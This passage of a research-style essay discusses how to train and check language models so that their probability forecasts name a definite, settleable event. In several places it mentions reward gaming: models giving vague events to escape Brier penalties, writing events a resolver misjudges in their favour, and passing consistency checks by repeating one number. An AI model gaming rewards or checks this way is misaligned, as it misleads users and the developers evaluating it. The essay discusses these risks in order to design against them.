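This proposal has two weaknesses. Many people who ask about unemployment have no threshold in mind, unlike the participants in the image study, who could usually answer questions because they could look at the target picture throughout. The simulated user should therefore sometimes reply "I don't know", and the model should then choose a threshold and state it. The criteria also contain details that hardly affect the forecast, such as a time zone. If the model earned the same reward for recovering each detail, it would learn to ask about trivia, so the reward should depend on how much each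 detail changes the probability.

Li and colleagues used two rewards to teach a model when and how to ask clarifying questions. The first scores a clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the chance that a fixed copy of the model produces the right answer. The second adds 0.3 for asking when the user's question is ambiguous, subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask in that case or for asking when the question is clear, and gives nothing for answering a clear question directly.

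In one example, a user asked for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model's request for "more context" yielded nothing useful, and its total was wrong. The trained model's question about which period the user meant led to the right answer. Users omit the time window just as often when they ask about the future.

The trained model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. When trained without the second reward, it did so on only 17% of the ambiguous questions. The 26% matters because only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous. In a test with that share, 1,000 questions would lead to about 140 useful requests and 218 unnecessary ones. The training also relied on labels showing which questions were ambiguous. For forecasts, these labels should depend on whether the possible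 readings would lead the user to different decisions.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model to guess, list several readings or ask for clarification, depending on stated penalties for extra turns and longer answers. A developer could set a high penalty for questions in a voice assistant and a lower one in a chat about a large investment.

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) rewards a model for pairing each reading of a request with its own answer. The reward depends on how many valid answers the model covers when a request is ambiguous, and it penalizes unnecessary alternatives when the request is clear. The method needs the valid answers but no labels for the readings. It also worked on unfamiliar kinds of data where imitation failed. For forecasts, this could teach a model to give one probability for each definition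 of a recession, though the developer would need a forecast or an outcome for every definition.

### Rewards from settled events

The most direct method is to let the model state its event, find out whether that event happened, and score the probability accordingly. The steps would be:

1. The developer records what the user needs to know, without showing it to the model.
2. The model replies with an event and a probability.
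3. A judge decides whether the event fits the user's need.
4. An independent resolver, which could be a person or a program, sees the stated event but not the probability, and settles it as yes, no or impossible to settle.
5. The model receives the bonus for fit, minus its Brier score.

This method avoids the averaging problem because it scores each probability against the event named in the reply. The judge in the third step limits the model's ability to choose an easy event.

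The reward also has to penalize events that nobody can settle. Without a penalty, a vague reply would get a perfect Brier score. With a penalty of 0.10, a vague reply would still do better than an honest forecast whenever the forecast's expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), is above 0.10, which is true for every probability *p* between about 11% and 89%. A penalty of 0.25 or more removes the incentive to be vague, because an honest forecast's expected Brier score is never above 0.25.

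Suppose a traveller will miss a connection if the flight is cancelled or more than 40 minutes late, and the chance of this is 15%. With a bonus of 1, a reply that gives 15% for this event scores about 0.87 on average. A reply that gives 8% for a delay of at least an hour scores about −0.07. A reply that only mentions a chance of being "late" scores −0.25 if the resolver can't determine whether that happened.

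Flights, rainfall and economic statistics would be good places to start because one measurement shows whether many possible events happened. A record of a 22-minute delay shows that the flight was at least 15 minutes late but not an hour late. A developer could use past data to score the model's probability for any threshold immediately, provided the model can't see the outcome.

Political events are harder. *Forecast-Dojo* has 18.8 million dated news articles and hides anything published after the forecast date, so a model can practise on past events without waiting for outcomes. But its recorded outcomes apply only to events as Polymarket defined them. If a model states a slightly different event, someone has to resolve it separately, and the news may not contain the answer. The model would also be trained on the resolver's mistakes, so it could learn to write events that the resolver tends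 to misjudge in its favour.

### Internal signals of ambiguity

A model may represent ambiguity internally even when its reply doesn't mention it. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) looked for signs of this in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They compared the average activations for ambiguous sentences with those for their clear rewrites. The difference gave them a direction associated with ambiguity.

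Pushing a model's activations in this direction made the model more likely to call a sentence ambiguous, especially if it was, but the effect was weak. The push could also lead a model to call a clear sentence ambiguous. In one case, a model described a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama" as slightly ambiguous, although only one person held the title.

The researchers then developed DART, a form of fine-tuning that penalizes changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions. It made the models' confidence much better calibrated and had little or no effect on their accuracy. It improved calibration more than ordinary fine-tuning or the same method with random directions, so the ambiguity directions themselves seem to have helped.

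DART was designed to improve confidence in answers, not to explain what an answer refers to. A model could learn to be less confident about an ambiguous question and still not mention the ambiguity. The directions also came from sentences whose words or grammar allow several meanings, whereas "Will my flight be late?" is clearly worded but doesn't specify how late counts as late. Researchers would first have to find out whether models represent such omissions in a similar way. If they do, the signal could prompt an assistant to list the possible events before it forecasts, but the assistant would still have to work out which one the user needs.

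## Checking that a model specifies its events

A developer who has trained a model to name its events still has to check that it does so on new questions. Calibration scores can't settle this, because a model can be well calibrated without telling users what its probabilities refer to. A fuller check could have five steps:

1. Collect real questions that invite a probability.
2. Mark which parts of the event specification each reply makes clear.
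3. Have independent resolvers settle the event that each reply names.
4. Change the threshold or time window, and check that the probability changes sensibly.
5. Ask readers which outcomes they think would count.

Researchers have tried versions of the middle three steps, mostly for other purposes. The procedure as a whole is a proposal.

### Collecting the questions

The developer needs questions from ordinary conversations, used with permission, because someone has already defined the events in questions from forecasting websites. It is better to draw conversations at random and have people pick out the relevant questions than to search for words such as "chance" or "likely". That search will miss many questions that invite a probability, such as "Should I book the earlier train?"

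A model could write the questions more quickly, but they might not resemble what people ask. Models also repeat themselves when asked for a wide range of topics, as Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*.

Before seeing any replies, the developer should write down what each user needs to know. The traveller who will miss a connection if the flight is more than 40 minutes late needs the chance of that delay or a cancellation. If the conversation doesn't show what the user needs, the developer can list the plausible readings of the question instead. The set should include pairs of questions that differ only in the user's plans, to show whether the model adjusts the event. It should also include some questions that already define the event, to show whether the model adds unnecessary definitions.

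The number of questions limits which faults the developer can find. If a model omits an important threshold in 5% of its replies, 100 replies will almost certainly include at least one omission. If it omits one in only 1% of its replies, there is a 37% chance that 100 replies will contain no omissions.

This step shows how often people ask for probabilities and how often the model gives them. It misses people who have stopped asking because earlier answers didn't help.

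### Marking the replies

Two people then independently mark each part of the specification in each reply as clear, missing but unimportant, or missing and important. A part is clear if the reply or the earlier conversation establishes it. A missing part is important if filling it in differently would change the probability enough to matter to the user. They should also write out the event in their own words. If they describe different events, the reply is unclear even if their marks agree.

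An AI marker would be cheaper, but it needs careful instructions. Yadav and colleagues had AI judges check 162 answers to questions about mutual funds. The judges caught figures with the wrong label only when told what each data field measured, and they still passed answers based on a different reading of the question from the user's, with no mention of the difference. A judge that only checks whether the data support a number will miss this fault, because the number correctly answers a different question. The instructions should therefore explicitly tell the judge to check whether the assistant chose between readings and whether it told the user.

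With a detailed codebook, AI marking can come close to human marking. In the same project, a person trained in finance marked 50 answers again without seeing the AI's marks. The person and the AI agreed on which answers were wrong with a kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Marking detects missing and needless parts, but it is worse at predicting which events will lead to disputes. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four models only the rules and dates of 1,098 Polymarket markets, half of which users had disputed, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, when guessing would give 50%.

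Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mostly from events in the world, such as conflicting reports, and not from the wording. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a badly worded market may never attract a dispute if its outcome is obvious or little money is at stake, and the models may have been poor at spotting bad wording. Either way, a developer shouldn't rely on a model's opinion that a description looks clear, because checking the description requires someone to try to settle the event.

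### Settling the events

As in training with settled events, the resolvers see the event but not the probability, and answer yes, no or "cannot settle". They should also cite their sources and name the weakest step in their argument, so that a person can check the doubtful cases quickly.

Bosse and colleagues did this on a large scale for forecasting questions that AI agents had written. They started with 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, along with explanations of revenue forecasts for large companies. Agents with web access used these to propose 14,073 rough questions, and other agents then added definitions, dates and sources. All the questions were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

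More agents then checked each question. One judged whether it was worth forecasting, another whether its wording was ambiguous, and a third whether an AI agent would be able to resolve it. A question had to get the highest rating from all three. The ambiguity checker had to imagine ten people looking at the question and its source, and ask "will they all broadly agree on the outcome?" It scored this from 0 to 100, and also checked the definitions, dates, numerical cutoffs and possible technicalities. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

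In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro resolved the questions. Two had the same prompt and the third had a different one. They disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%, and an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then acted as a tiebreaker. Overall, 436 questions resolved as yes, 1,058 resolved as no, and 5 were annulled.

An expert forecaster also resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, taking 13 minutes per question on average, and found four mistakes in the automatic results. Two questions had the wrong answer, and two should have been annulled. The expert annulled those two and a third that the automatic system had also annulled, all because the necessary data did not exist. A government shutdown had stopped the data collection for one question, and the permitted sources for the other two never published the required figures.

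From these three cases, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 3.9% of their questions need annulment, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is above 3% because they began by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. With three annulments in 100 questions, that assumption gives an average estimate of (3 + 1) ÷ (100 + 2), or 3.9%.

They compare this with a rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system writes questions at least as good as those people write. If the true rate for their questions were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer annulments only about 4% of the time, so their rate is probably lower. But they give no source for the Metaculus figure. Their questions also ran for less than three months, while some on Metaculus run for years, which leaves more time for a source to disappear or an assumption to fail.

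Expert forecasters rated the quality of 149 questions. They accepted 75.2%, rejected 25 (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting, and rejected 12 (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, which is probably a misprint, since 75.2% of 149 is 112 and the published counts total 159. The experts thought that about 8% of the questions were unlikely to resolve successfully, twice the estimated annulment rate. A flawed question can still resolve successfully if nothing happens that exposes the flaw.

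Stronger models generally forecast these questions better. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 had 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.179. This suggests that the outcomes weren't mostly noise, but it doesn't show that readers would understand the questions.

The 3.9% also applies only to questions that passed a strict selection. An assistant can't discard eight out of every nine user questions and answer only the clearest, so its developer should report how often resolvers fail to settle the events in all the replies that give a probability.

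A developer who wants a more precise estimate needs a person to check more events. To measure a rate near 4% to within two percentage points, a person would have to resolve about 370 events. At 13 minutes each, that would take about 80 hours.

### Why agreement can overstate clarity

The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions. All five annulments came from Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. The other 1,368 could be annulled only by the Gemini agents. At the rate the human check implies, about 59 of the 1,499 questions needed annulment.

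Bosse and colleagues observed that Gemini tended to rely on search snippets without checking whether the rules permitted the source. One question was whether a US government page would list certain grants between two dates. Gemini looked at the current page, found that the latest update fell within the period, and resolved the question. Claude Opus 4.5 either concluded that the current page couldn't settle the question or found archived copies from the right dates. The printed prompt may have made Gemini's tendency worse, because it calls for a true or false answer and mentions annulment only in a question about weaknesses in the argument.

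Copies of one model also tend to interpret words the same way. The two Gemini agents with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third agent on about 100. If a model always takes "late" to mean at least 15 minutes late, a hundred copies will agree on what a reply means by "late" even though the reply never mentions 15 minutes.

Disagreement between models from different developers is a useful warning, but their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta resolve 1,189 Kalshi questions from the same evidence. When all three agreed, they matched Kalshi's answer 88% of the time, compared with 58% when they split two to one.

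The three models often made mistakes on the same questions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. A majority vote was right 83% of the time, compared with about 91% if their errors had been independent. One question asked whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. The rules were about words in the lyrics, but one model thought "Star" was a performer. The other two read the rules correctly but missed the word, so all three gave the same wrong answer for different reasons.

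Other studies have also found that different models make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company or were more accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got six of 46 science questions wrong. These studies measure accuracy rather than how often models share a misreading of an event, but they give a developer no reason to assume that three models will interpret an event independently.

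Kota also let the models read one another's reasoning before answering again, and accuracy fell to 76%. By his count, the models changed only 88 answers, for a net loss of two correct ones. That loss is too small to explain most of the drop, which he attributes to confident models persuading others to adopt their mistakes. Resolvers should still answer separately, because agreement reached after discussion doesn't show that the original wording was clear.

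Checks that use real outcomes can also miss ambiguity. In the flight example, 65% of flights have no delay and 8% are at least an hour late. If one resolver counts any delay as late and another counts only delays of an hour or more, they will agree on these 73% of flights even though they define "late" differently. A developer should therefore also give resolvers invented outcomes close to the possible thresholds, such as delays of 6, 20 and 50 minutes.

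It would also help to plant some events that nobody could settle, such as a forecast that relies on a report no one will publish. The share that resolvers catch shows how far to trust them when they report no problem with other events. In the FutureSearch check, the automatic system caught one out of three, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

With these precautions, the third step can detect missing definitions and unavailable sources, but it can't show whether the event is the one the user wanted or whether the probability is for that event.

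### Changing the threshold and the window

The probability that a delay exceeds a threshold cannot rise as the threshold rises. Likewise, extending a time window cannot reduce the probability that an event happens within it, because every company that announces job cuts by June has also announced them by December.

To check this, the developer takes the event in a reply and asks about versions with other thresholds and dates. Each version should go into a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may simply adjust the next one to fit. Suppose the question is whether a company will announce job cuts from January onwards:

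| By June | By December | What the two answers imply |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | Impossible, because the longer window includes the shorter one |
| 30% | 30% | No chance that the first announcement comes after June |
| 30% | 45% | A 21% chance of an announcement after June if there is none before |

The figure in the last row is the extra 15 percentage points divided by the 70% chance of no announcement by June. If the risk were the same in both halves of the year, the probability by December would be 1 − 0.7², or 51%.

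The middle row obeys the rule, so it passes a standard consistency check. But a model whose answers don't depend on the window will produce this row too, and it will pass every such check by repeating one number. To test whether a model specifies its events, the developer should therefore count suspiciously equal answers as well as impossible ones.

Equal answers are sometimes right. If the company will decide in May and has ruled out any later cuts, the chance may be 30% for both dates. The best test cases are therefore those where data show how much the probability should change. In the flight example, a model that gives 20% for a delay of at least 15 minutes should give about 8% for a delay of at least an hour.

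Researchers first used such checks on language models' forecasts to find errors without waiting for outcomes. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked models to predict quantities that can't fall over time, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2025, 2028 and later years. GPT-4's answers seriously broke the expected order in 16% of cases, and GPT-3.5's in 42%. The researchers also prompted GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question, so that its probabilities for the two would add up to 100%. Serious errors of that kind fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between its answers to paraphrased questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. A model trained to handle dates consistently might therefore still ignore thresholds.

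In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks of whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. They measured each inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed one check, which used pairs of events in which the first implies the second, on 18% to 29% of pairs, depending on the questions and the measure. An inconsistency counted as a failure only if it was at least about as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. The researchers point out that a model could pass several of the checks by always answering 50%.

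Newer models still make these errors. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, give the example of a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. They tested a forecaster based on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, which searched the web and answered each question separately. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 percentage points more or less than 100%. In chains of events where each implied the next, it sometimes gave the next event a lower probability, which is inconsistent. These drops averaged about two points per step, counting steps without a drop as zero.

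Changing both election forecasts to 45% is a simple repair that satisfies the rule, but it implies that the candidate has no chance of winning by between 1% and 5%. The forecast no longer depends on the threshold. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the repair also makes a correct forecast wrong.

Yuan and colleagues instead trained a small model to read the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the reasoning behind them, and then revise the forecasts. This reduced the errors in chains of events by 83% and improved the average Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the improvement in the Brier score was less than a third as large. Another model, which had no special training, removed all the inconsistencies when it revised the forecasts but made the Brier score 4% worse, so passing all these checks doesn't mean that the forecasts are good.

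*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports better results, with most models scoring very well on a similar check. Its checks compare the possible outcomes of a single forecasting event, and models may be more likely to keep their answers in order when they consider the outcomes together. Users usually ask about one threshold at a time, so asking about each threshold in a separate conversation is a more realistic test.

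Another check is to ask again with the event specified in full. If a model says there is a 20% chance that a flight will be "late", the developer can ask in a new conversation for the chance that it arrives at least 15 minutes late. If the answer is 35%, the original 20% was probably for some other event, or for none in particular. A model's answers also vary when the same question is repeated, so the developer should ask each question perhaps ten times and compare the averages.

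Changing the event in these ways detects probabilities that don't depend on the stated event. It misses a model that gives sensible probabilities for every threshold but leaves the threshold it used out of its answers to users.

### Asking readers what would count

The final step is to test whether people understand the reply, preferably by describing concrete outcomes and asking whether each would count as the event. When asked to explain the reply, people often repeat the forecast, and the rain surveys showed how much multiple-choice results depend on the wording of the options.

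Suppose the reply gives a chance that "tomorrow's 9:40 to Boston will reach the gate at least 15 minutes late". Readers could judge these outcomes:

| What happens | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The plane reaches the gate 6 minutes late | No |
| The plane reaches the gate 20 minutes late | Yes |
| The plane leaves 30 minutes late but reaches the gate on time | No |
| The plane lands on time, waits for a free gate and parks 18 minutes late | Yes |

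The developer should decide the correct answers before the test and offer readers "can't tell" as a third option. Each reader should see only one version of the reply, chosen at random, because someone who has read the precise version will know what the vague one was meant to say. If the earlier checks have identified the event that the model's number was for, that event determines the correct answers for a vague reply. Otherwise, the developer can measure how many readers choose the most common answer.

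The test needs enough readers to separate a real improvement from luck. Suppose 70% of readers would judge an outcome correctly after reading the old wording, and 85% after the new one. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of finding one when none exists. The number of readers needed for each version is then

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.70)²

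This comes to about 118 readers per version, or roughly 240 in total. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For a 90% chance of detection, each version would need about 158 readers. To test only whether one wording does better than a fixed standard of 70%, the developer needs about 64 readers.

A test with 20 readers would reveal little. If 14 answered correctly, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

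These calculations assume one judgement per reader. If each reader judges several outcomes, that reader's answers will be correlated, because someone who thinks "late" refers to departure will make several similar mistakes. With six judgements per reader and a correlation of 0.3 between them, each judgement provides 40% as much information as an independent one. The developer would then need about 295 judgements, or 50 readers, for each version.

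Even a large test of one reply is weak evidence about the model's other replies. Giving 50 different replies to a few readers each is a better test of the model as a whole than giving one reply to hundreds.

By the same arithmetic, the ten-person test from the FutureSearch study is demanding. If ten independent readers each have an 85% chance of judging an outcome correctly, all ten will be right only about 20% of the time. For all ten to be right half the time, each needs a 93% chance. The FutureSearch agents only imagined ten people, so their scores don't show that real readers would agree this often.

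A reader test detects words that seem precise to the developer but not to users. It may overstate how well people understand replies in ordinary use, because readers who are asked about a 6-minute delay look for the threshold. It also can't detect a clear description of the wrong event, such as a four-hour delay when the traveller has only 40 minutes to spare. To catch this, the developer has to compare the reply with the need recorded in the first step.

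### A filled-in scoring sheet

Suppose a traveller with no connection to catch asks, "I'm on the 9:40 to Boston tomorrow. Will it be late?" One model replies, "There's a 20% chance your flight will be late." Another replies, "There's about a 25% chance that it'll reach the gate at least 15 minutes late." The true frequency of delays of at least 15 minutes is 20%. All the test results below are invented.

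| Check | "20% chance your flight will be late" | "About 25% chance that it'll reach the gate at least 15 minutes late" |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Missing and important: could be departure or arrival | Clear |
| Threshold | Missing and important | Clear |
| Time window | Clear from the question | Clear from the question |
| Place or population | Clear from the question | Clear from the question |
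| Conditions | Missing but unimportant: cancellation would add 2.4 points | Missing but unimportant: cancellation would add about 2 points |
| Source of truth | Missing but unimportant | Missing but unimportant |
| Fit to the user's need | Can't judge without a threshold | Good |
| Resolvers, on four invented outcomes | Agree on two | Agree on all four |
| Chance of a delay of at least 15 minutes, asked separately | 20% | 25% |
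| Chance of a delay of at least an hour, asked separately | 8% | 10% |
| Readers who judge outcomes correctly | 64% | 91% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.160 for 15 minutes, but 0.250 for any delay and 0.088 for an hour | 0.163 |
| Result | Fail: state the outcome and threshold | Pass: improve the estimate |

The first model forecasts better. Its 20% is correct for a delay of at least 15 minutes, and its probability falls, as it should, when the threshold rises. But the traveller can't tell that the number refers to 15 minutes, and more than a third of readers' judgements are wrong. The second model's estimate is five percentage points too high, which worsens its Brier score by only 0.0025.

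The developer shouldn't add the rows together, because a good forecast would then make up for a missing threshold. A simple rule is to fail any reply that omits an important part, whatever its Brier score, and to report accuracy separately for the replies that pass.
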